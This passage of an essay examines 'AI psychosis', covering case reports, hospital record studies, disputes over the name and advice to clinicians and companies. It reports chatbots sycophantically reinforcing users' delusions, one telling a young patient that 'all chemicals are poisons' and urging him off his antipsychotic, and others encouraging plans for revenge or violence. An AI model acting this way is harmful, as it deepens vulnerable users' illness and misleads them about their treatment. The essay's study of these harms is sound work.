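Pierre and colleagues' list of factors that a careful history might uncover has the same weakness. Some of them, such as undiagnosed mood disorders and a family history of psychosis, would be useful for a psychiatrist to know about. But the list also includes recent stress, caffeine and a willingness to suspend disbelief, and almost every adult has at least one of those. The Danish man would count as vulnerable because his parents were ill.

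Girgis believes that most people have a few unusual ideas. If so, almost everyone has something that a chatbot could strengthen, and to explain why healthy people are safe, he has to assume that their conviction stops rising long before it reaches 100% on his scale. This is probably true of most people, given how many use agreeable chatbots without becoming delusional. It is much less certain that it is true of every healthy person after two months of constant encouragement. Jutla and colleagues, including Girgis, think that most reported cases involve amplification but say a chatbot could potentially "foster the introduction of a nascent delusion".

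Researchers could test the theory by recording signs of vulnerability (family history, personality and unusual ideas) in a group of people, then following them for several years. If heavy chatbot users who had seemed healthy at the start became psychotic more often than similar people who rarely used chatbots, hidden vulnerability would be a poor explanation, unless vulnerable people were more likely to use chatbots heavily. The study would have to be enormous, because psychosis is rare among people with no obvious risk factors.

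Following the Danish man for longer would also help. If he has another manic episode without a chatbot, it will seem more likely that he has bipolar disorder and that ChatGPT was involved in the first episode partly by chance.

Finding a vulnerability would not rule out the chatbot as a cause, because someone with a genetic risk might never have become ill without the chatbot. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose an interaction in which a user's vulnerabilities and habits combine with a chatbot's sycophancy and false statements. Girgis and Østergaard could both accept that, since even Østergaard's case report describes the Danish man's predisposition as "limited" rather than absent. They disagree mainly about how vulnerable a person must be before a chatbot becomes dangerous, which nobody has measured.

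### What hospital records show

Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients seen in the Central Denmark Region between September 2022 and June 2025. They looked for notes containing "chatbot", "ChatGPT" or any of twenty variant spellings that ChatGPT had suggested, and found 181 notes on 126 people. In *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, they report that 38 patients had used chatbots in ways that may have harmed their mental health.

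Delusions were the main problem in 11 of the 38 cases, the largest group. Others involved suicidal thoughts, eating disorders, mania or compulsive checking. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that might have helped them, such as for company or to understand their symptoms.

Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 mental health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, from December 2022 to April 2026. They found 73 patients who had a psychotic disorder and a relevant mention of AI in their records. According to their notes, 28 had used a chatbot in a way that made their psychosis worse, and 17 had used one without apparent harm. The other 28 had delusions involving AI but no recorded chatbot use.

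Of the 28 whose psychosis had worsened, 17 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 whose chatbot use was harmless and 8 of the 28 with delusions about AI. This supports Girgis's belief that the early stage of psychosis is especially dangerous. The researchers thought the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and brought on new symptoms in three previously healthy people. They judged that AI had become the object of the delusion in six more cases, and one case fitted no category.

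These are the best figures available for Girgis's claim that chatbots usually strengthen delusions rather than create them, but they are not very firm. The researchers had clinicians' notes rather than chat logs, and nobody had validated their categories against patients. The researchers put no one in the category for delusions that user and chatbot develop together, but a clinician's summary may not show who introduced which idea.

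People having a first episode of psychosis may also have had another mental illness before. Of the 28 patients, 25 had a history of psychiatric medication. Only 11 had been psychotic before, so at least 14 of the 17 first-episode patients must have had such a history. Unless the records include drugs prescribed for the episode itself, most of these 17 had already been treated for something else.

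Neither study can give a rate for the general population. The Vanderbilt cases amount to 0.013% of everyone who received mental health care there, including people with no psychotic disorder. The percentage would be much higher among psychotic patients and could be higher or lower among all chatbot users. Both searches missed people who never sought treatment and patients whose clinicians did not ask about chatbots or did not record the answer.

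The studies cannot prove causation either. Even if a note accurately records that a patient's delusions grew while he was using ChatGPT, they might have grown just as much without it. Bergson and colleagues point out that 24 of the 28 cases date from after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. But that period made up more than half of the study, and chatbot use was increasing anyway.

They also say their 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which Shah and Morrin convert to 560,000 people. The comparison is weak because OpenAI's figure is five times as high, covers a single week and includes people who would have been ill without a chatbot.

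When Girgis told the National Academy of Medicine that reported cases were in the "double digits", he was relying on news reports and lawsuits. He said better figures would probably come soon, and the Vanderbilt study has since added 28 cases from one medical center. More than 100 therapists and psychiatrists described their experiences, most of them negative, for a *New York Times* report summarized in Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization*. One psychologist at Vanderbilt had seen seven patients in a year whose delusions escalated after long conversations with AI. That is a quarter of the number the study found in the whole medical center over more than three years. The psychologist may see an unusual number of such patients, but the records may also miss many of them.

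Østergaard told Aarhus University that the Danish cases were "the tip of the iceberg". There are almost certainly others, since his group could find only cases that a clinician had written down. But his study cannot show how many, and he acknowledges that part of the increase over time probably came from staff becoming more aware of chatbots.

### Recovery and relapse

Girgis told ReachMD that a psychotic disorder becomes "syndromal, fulminant, and irreversible" when conviction rises from 99% to 100%. If he means the delusions cannot go away, he is wrong about several of the patients above. The woman Pierre and colleagues describe lost her delusions within a week of entering hospital, and Treuer and Incze's patient recovered over several weeks with an antipsychotic, better sleep, psychotherapy and less chatbot use.

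The Danish man recovered without an antipsychotic. In hospital he received sedatives, including one injection against his will, and continued to get encouraging replies from ChatGPT. He left after five days with a prescription for olanzapine, an antipsychotic that he later said he had never taken. He also admitted that he was still psychotic when he left and had known what to say to be discharged. Three weeks later, clinicians found no delusions and he understood that he had been psychotic. At seven months he had no symptoms and a full-time job. Shah and Morrin's patient took olanzapine at first, but later refused it and continued to improve.

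Nobody scored these people's conviction, so Girgis could object that none of them had reached 100%. But Shah and Morrin call their patient's delusions "fixed", and the Danish man believed his strongly enough to act on them. If recovery were taken as proof that a patient had never been fully convinced, no recovery could count against Girgis's claim.

His longer explanation to the National Academy of Medicine is more moderate. He distinguishes remission, in which symptoms disappear, from a cure, which would also remove the risk of relapse. He says about 10% of patients achieve almost complete remission. Roughly a third have extremely good outcomes, a third fair and a third very bad. Almost all of those who do very well take medication for life. He therefore seems to use "irreversible" to mean that a person who has been fully psychotic will always be vulnerable to another episode.

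The woman in Pierre's report fits this description, because she relapsed after her psychiatrist stopped the antipsychotic. The Danish man has so far done well without one, but seven months is too short to show that he will stay well. Jutla and colleagues make a milder claim, that a delusion held with complete conviction "may, in effect, be impossible to challenge". This is much safer, because a doctor may be unable to argue a patient out of a delusion that still disappears a few weeks later.

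Girgis's pessimism may come partly from his work on schizophrenia. The Danish man's final diagnosis was a single manic episode with psychotic symptoms, and Pierre and colleagues thought their patient had either manic psychosis or brief psychotic disorder. Mania comes in episodes, and many people have no delusions between them. Brief psychotic disorder lasts less than a month by definition and ends with a return to normal functioning, although it can recur. Shah and Morrin considered schizophrenia less likely in their patient partly because he eventually recovered without an antipsychotic.

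Of the 28 Vanderbilt patients, seven had schizophrenia, seven had bipolar disorder with psychotic features and three had brief psychotic disorder. Eight had unspecified psychosis, which may later turn out to be any of these. Girgis's outlook could be right for the patients with schizophrenia but too bleak for many of the others.

Published case reports may also make recovery look more common than it is, because patients who have recovered are better able to consent to publication. The Danish man read and approved his report. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old who was doing less well. He already believed that online media contained coded messages for him when he entered a programme for first-episode psychosis. After six weeks on an antipsychotic, he had improved only slightly and was spending most evenings alone with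 a chatbot.

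## The term "AI psychosis" and the advice to clinicians and companies

No diagnostic manual lists "AI psychosis". Doctors gave the patients in the published reports ordinary diagnoses, such as a manic episode with psychotic symptoms. Researchers do not agree on a definition. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), a study of chatbot safety led by Joshua Au Yeung of King's College London, defined the term as the onset or worsening of "adverse psychological/psychiatric symptoms" after intense or prolonged use of generative AI. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* points out that this definition could include someone with an anxiety disorder who worries more and sleeps less but has a sound grasp of reality.

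Critics object to the term because it implies that AI is the cause, because most cases show delusions without the other signs of psychosis, and because it groups different kinds of events under one name.

Sarma told UCSF Magazine that he dislikes the implication in "AI psychosis" that AI directly causes the psychosis, "which may not be true". The term "AI-induced psychosis" makes that implication explicit. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* compares it to "job loss psychosis", a name nobody would use even though losing a job may contribute to a breakdown. But psychiatry does name some illnesses after a cause, such as substance-induced psychosis, and the paper acknowledges that people who develop it also seem to have some predisposition. A patient's vulnerability is therefore not enough reason to reject a name that gives AI as the cause. A better reason is that there is strong evidence that drugs such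 as amphetamines can bring on psychosis, but nothing comparable yet for chatbots.

The symptoms are a weaker reason to object to the term. Morrin told Scientific American that the cases his team analysed showed clear delusions but none of the hallucinations or disordered thoughts typical of a chronic illness such as schizophrenia. Girgis agrees that the problem is "almost exclusively" delusions. But by his own definition one delusion is enough for psychosis, so the term is imprecise rather than wrong. Morrin's team was also working from press reports, which could easily omit a hallucination. Hospital patients have had more varied symptoms. Pierre's patient was disorganized as well as deluded, and some of the Vanderbilt patients had schizophrenia, which normally requires at least one symptom besides delusions.

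John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who specializes in psychosis, is more concerned about the range of cases the term covers. In the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026), he complains that "any time AI is involved at all, it gets labeled AI psychosis". He thinks this draws attention away from people whom a chatbot may really have made psychotic. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* adds that people also use the label for someone who has fallen in love with a chatbot, which need not be an illness, since companies design these products to encourage attachment. If such people expect others to call them psychotic, they may hide the relationship from the relatives and doctors best placed to notice trouble.

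Even when people are clearly delusional, the subject of the delusion is a poor guide to treatment. Someone convinced that the neighbours are spying on him, or that a chatbot is a god, may have schizophrenia, delusional disorder or Alzheimer's disease, and these may need different care. This seems the most serious of the objections, because a doctor who diagnosed only "AI psychosis" could miss the illness that needs treating.

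### How Girgis uses the term

Girgis has used language that an article he co-wrote criticizes. He spoke of "AI psychosis" throughout his National Academy of Medicine interview, and he told ReachMD that the term means "large language model-induced psychosis or chatbot-induced psychosis". In November 2025, Jutla and colleagues, including Girgis, called "AI-induced psychosis" and similar labels "imprecise and potentially misleading". They argued that such labels obscure the patient's underlying vulnerabilities and give the technology "undue agency or mystique". The ReachMD interview mentions a preprint that came out that same month, so he had not simply used the term earlier and then dropped it.

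Most of this can be reconciled. In the interviews, Girgis uses the public's term and then explains that he means reinforcement of an idea the user already has. On his account, even "chatbot-induced psychosis" can be literally correct. Someone who is 90% convinced of an idea is not yet psychotic, so a chatbot that raises their conviction to 100% has helped to produce the psychosis, even though the user supplied the idea. But a listener who misses the explanation will probably conclude that chatbots can make anyone psychotic, which Girgis does not believe.

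His treatment of suicide is harder to square with the article. He told the National Academy of Medicine that cases in which a chatbot reinforces suicidal thoughts are "technically not AI psychosis", but that he puts them "under the same umbrella" because the mechanism is the same. Jutla and colleagues use one such death, that of 16-year-old Adam Raine, as a reason to distrust the label, since his symptoms concerned mood rather than psychosis. If reinforcement is what the cases have in common, a name that refers to psychosis is a bad choice for the group. *The Psychogenic Machine* suggested "LLM-induced psychological destabilisation", which would cover both, though it again assumes the cause. (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot.)

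### The proposed replacements

Pierre and Sarma prefer "AI-associated psychosis", which Sarma told UCSF they chose "because we don't really know what the relationship is". The name fits whether heavy chatbot use is a symptom of the psychosis, a trigger or something that makes it worse. It also fits cases where the two are unrelated. Many people with psychosis use chatbots for ordinary purposes, and Bergson and colleagues had to set aside patients who had, for example, only looked up recipes. The term "associated" is therefore only useful with some rule about which kinds of use count.

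Morrin's group has favoured "AI-associated delusions", which also avoids the objection about symptoms. *Delusions by design?* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include the psychosis researcher James MacCabe, uses the term. Augustin and colleagues, who also include Morrin, define such delusions as persistent false beliefs that are "actively co-constructed and elaborated through sustained AI interaction". This definition requires much more than association. To apply it, a doctor would have to know what the chatbot contributed, which usually means reading the chat log. A delusion that was fully formed before the conversation, and that the chatbot merely accepted, would apparently not qualify.

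A name based on delusional disorder, an illness in which delusions are the main symptom, would be even narrower. The Vanderbilt records give it little support, since none of the 28 patients whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use had that diagnosis.

Torous and two co-authors, the computer scientist Matthew Flathers and the patient adviser Spencer Roux, prefer describing the chatbot's role in each case to giving all the cases one name. They distinguish four roles. A chatbot is a catalyst if it triggers psychotic symptoms in someone with no history of psychotic illness, and an amplifier if it worsens the symptoms of someone with such a history. It is a coauthor if it develops a harmful story with the user and encourages dangerous acts. Torous's example is a British teenager who broke into Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill the queen, after a chatbot had reinforced his belief that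 he was an assassin. The fourth role is object, which applies if the delusion is about the chatbot itself.

Distinguishing these roles could be useful in treatment. Torous imagines a person developing schizophrenia who comes to believe that a chatbot has supernatural powers. The chatbot is the object of the delusion, and taking it away would probably not stop the schizophrenia. In his other example, a patient was managing an illness well until an all-night romance with a chatbot kept her from sleeping and seeing other people. Here the chatbot is an amplifier, and limiting its use is much more likely to help.

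But one case can fit several roles. Alex Taylor, the man in Florida who believed that OpenAI had killed his ChatGPT companion, already had schizophrenia, had a delusion about the chatbot and received encouragement for his plans for revenge. ChatGPT was therefore an amplifier, an object and a coauthor. The Vanderbilt researchers assigned each patient a single role, which may be one reason they found no coauthors. Their raters agreed 83.3% of the time, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody has clinically validated the scheme.

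The distinction between an amplifier and a catalyst is also unclear for Girgis's typical patient. Suppose a woman has an attenuated delusion but no diagnosis, and a chatbot raises her conviction to 100%. Torous, as Harvard Gazette reports his definitions, uses "amplifier" only for patients with a documented history of psychosis or delusions, so he would call her chatbot a catalyst. Bergson and colleagues count any worsening of existing symptoms as amplification, so they would call it an amplifier. Their finding of 18 amplifiers and three catalysts therefore depends partly on their definition. Under Torous's stricter definition, some of the 18 might have been catalysts, which would make chatbots look more like a cause of new illness.

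### The case for keeping the familiar name

Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”*, use the popular term "strictly as a descriptive and heuristic label", not as a new diagnosis. They fit the cases into an established model in which stress acts on existing vulnerability, and they treat the chatbot as a new source of stress that is available day and night. Olisaeloka and colleagues also use "AI psychosis", as shorthand for cases that others call either "induced" or "associated". Some psychiatrists use wording that implies causation, as in the American Psychiatric Association's podcast episode *AI-Induced Psychosis with Dr. Adrian Preda*.

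In *An Echo Chamber of One*, Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) weigh the arguments for and against formal recognition. A well-known name could help doctors notice a pattern they would otherwise miss, much as adding gaming disorder to diagnostic manuals drew attention to problem gaming. Agreed criteria would let researchers count cases and let regulators record them as they do drug side effects. But recognition could turn anecdotes into an official syndrome too early, and doctors can already note a chatbot as a contributing factor under existing diagnoses. Au Yeung and colleagues leave the question open and use "AI-associated psychosis" in the meantime.

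Most of these benefits do not depend on a new diagnosis. Doctors can ask about chatbots and regulators can log complaints without one, but researchers need a shared definition to compare their figures.

*Rethinking AI Psychosis* rejects "AI psychosis" as a psychiatric term but argues that it is politically useful, because an alarming name puts pressure on companies. The paper's own example suggests that the pressure does not last. OpenAI made GPT-5 less agreeable after public criticism, but users complained that it was cold, and within weeks the company made it friendlier again.

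The Swedish psychologists Per Carlbring and Gerhard Andersson doubt that the term describes anything fundamentally new. In *AI psychosis is not a new threat* (2025), they call the phenomenon "a contemporary presentation of familiar psychopathology". *Rethinking AI Psychosis* traces delusions about technology back to an account published in 1810 of James Tilly Matthews, who thought a machine called an "air loom" was influencing him.

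Carlbring and Andersson admit that chatbots converse, unlike books and films, and that this makes the problem more serious. Torous says he can convincingly tell a patient that the television is not talking to them, but a chatbot "really does talk to you". Carlbring and Andersson argue well against inventing a new disease, but their argument is much less reassuring about the risk, because a new trigger may make an old illness more common or more severe.

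### One patient under five names

Pierre and colleagues treated a 26-year-old woman who believed she could reach her dead brother through ChatGPT. Her case shows how much the name given to such a condition can change the claim being made about it.

| Name | What it implies about her | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| "AI-induced psychosis" | ChatGPT made her ill | Uncertain, because lost sleep and a stimulant preceded both episodes |
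| AI-associated psychosis | She became psychotic during intense chatbot use | Yes, but it leaves ChatGPT's role open |
| AI-associated delusions, as Augustin and colleagues define them | She and ChatGPT developed the belief together | The chat log supports this for the first episode, but the name omits her disorganization |
| Catalyst | ChatGPT triggered symptoms in someone who had never been psychotic | It fits her history, but the cause is still uncertain |
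| Object | Her delusions were about ChatGPT | Partly, because she believed that it was testing her |

"AI psychosis" could mean any of these. Her doctors could not have used the term in any of these senses to decide which drug to prescribe or when to stop it, so they needed an ordinary diagnosis.

### Advice to clinicians

Girgis mainly advises reducing or ending a person's use of the chatbot. "That should be adequate," he told the National Academy of Medicine, though he added that a clinician would consider other treatments. He told ReachMD that he would approach heavy use like any other bad habit, by winning the patient's cooperation and explaining what may be going on. He asks families to watch for long hours with a chatbot, isolation, and trouble at work or school.

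"Adequate" is plausible for someone whose conviction is still at 30%, and Girgis says the aim is to act before a delusion becomes fixed. The advice would be risky for someone already psychotic. He cites no trial even for the milder cases, and Jutla and colleagues concede that the literature offers "limited guidance for clinical practice".

*Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) summarizes the case of a 19-year-old described by Palaniyappan and Krishnadas. He called his chatbot Noah and considered it the only one who understood him. It had endorsed his fear of medication, telling him that "all chemicals are poisons", and encouraged him not to take his antipsychotic. He improved after his doctors switched him to a long-acting injection, taught him about his illness, worked on his chatbot use and helped him rebuild contact with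 other people. The injection alone might explain the recovery, because it ensured that he got the drug, so this single case cannot settle whether the other measures helped. His attachment to Noah also suggests that taking a chatbot away from a lonely patient could leave him with nobody to talk to, unless someone helps him replace it.

Other psychiatrists put more emphasis on finding out whether patients use chatbots. Østergaard's 2023 advice, which MDLinx's *AI-induced psychosis* quotes, was meant partly to help clinicians guide patients who use chatbots, which is difficult unless clinicians ask about that use. Sakata told Slow Boring that doctors should ask about AI "the way we ask about alcohol or sleep", and Bergson and colleagues also recommend routine questions. Asking takes little effort, carries little risk and does not require settling whether chatbots cause delusions. It might have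 helped the Danish man, whose emergency doctors did not follow up when he mentioned ChatGPT.

Sarma is developing a questionnaire to make such screening more systematic. Some questions come from screening for gambling and gaming problems, such as whether patients hide their use or have tried to stop and failed. Others are specific to chatbots and cover whether patients can still complete tasks without one, prefer its company to that of family and friends, trust it over human experts, or believe that it is conscious. Sarma says no single answer is necessarily worrying, but a combination may be.

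A questionnaire about dependence may work better for long attachments than for sudden crises. Pierre's patient, who became psychotic after about two nights of intense use, might have scored low a few days earlier.

Sarma is also leading a study in which researchers ask patients at UCSF clinics for their chat logs and compare the logs with what the clinics know about the patients' mental health. If changes in the logs reliably appear before a crisis, companies could use them to decide when to restrict access or alert a child's parents. The logs might also help answer Sarma's question about the showers by showing whether patients began to use chatbots more before or after their first symptoms.

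Chatbots may be more useful when a clinician supervises their use. Abesadze and colleagues say chatbots have shown promise in teaching patients about their illness, particularly with safeguards and clinical oversight. Supervision might have exposed Noah's advice about medication sooner. Jutla and colleagues, however, call the use of chatbots in clinical care "premature" and advise clinicians not to recommend them for therapy. Girgis nonetheless told ReachMD that he is "a proponent of AI" and values it for monitoring patients' moods, tracking their response to treatment and predicting the course of an illness. In those uses, the clinician interprets the output and the patient does not confide in a chatbot.

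### Advice to companies

Girgis wants chatbots to remind users frequently that they are not talking to a person. This could help some people, since roughly 10% to 20% of American adults believed AI systems were already conscious, according to a 2026 poll cited by Au Yeung and colleagues. But a reminder would not change how well the conversation flows or how much the chatbot seems to understand the user. Those were the main reasons 68% of participants rated GPT-4o as human-like in a study of 3,500 people in ten countries, which Au Yeung and colleagues also cite.

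When a user writes something delusional, Girgis thinks the chatbot should end the discussion and refer the person to help. His suggested reply begins "It's really hard for me to confirm some of these things". This is far better than agreeing, although the first-person wording doesn't fit well with his request for reminders. In another experiment that Au Yeung and colleagues describe, people trusted a chatbot more and found it more human when it called itself "I" instead of "the system".

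Carlbring and Andersson would keep the conversation going longer. They want software to detect signs of delusion and switch the chatbot into a safer mode, in which it acknowledges the user's distress without endorsing the belief, offers other explanations and encourages contact with trusted people. In clinical products, the software would also pass worrying conversations to trained staff. Hudon and Stip similarly suggest "reality-testing" prompts, modelled on cognitive behavioural therapy for psychosis, in which a therapist helps the patient question a belief without attacking it. Evidence supports that therapy when a human delivers it, but a program may be unable to judge when a gentle question will help and when it will sound like interest in the delusion. Girgis's approach is simpler and harder to get wrong, but a frightened user might feel rejected by a refusal and a list of phone numbers.

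Researchers have tested chatbots' replies much more thoroughly than any of these remedies. *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* had clinicians grade ChatGPT's replies, and *The Psychogenic Machine* found that models offered a safety intervention in only about 40% of the turns that called for one. Girgis takes newer models' better scores as evidence that companies can improve their products, and they probably can. But a clinician's approval of a reply is only indirect evidence that it would lower a patient's conviction in a delusion. To find out, researchers would need to compare patients who receive different replies, or different limits on their chatbot use, and measure their conviction over time.
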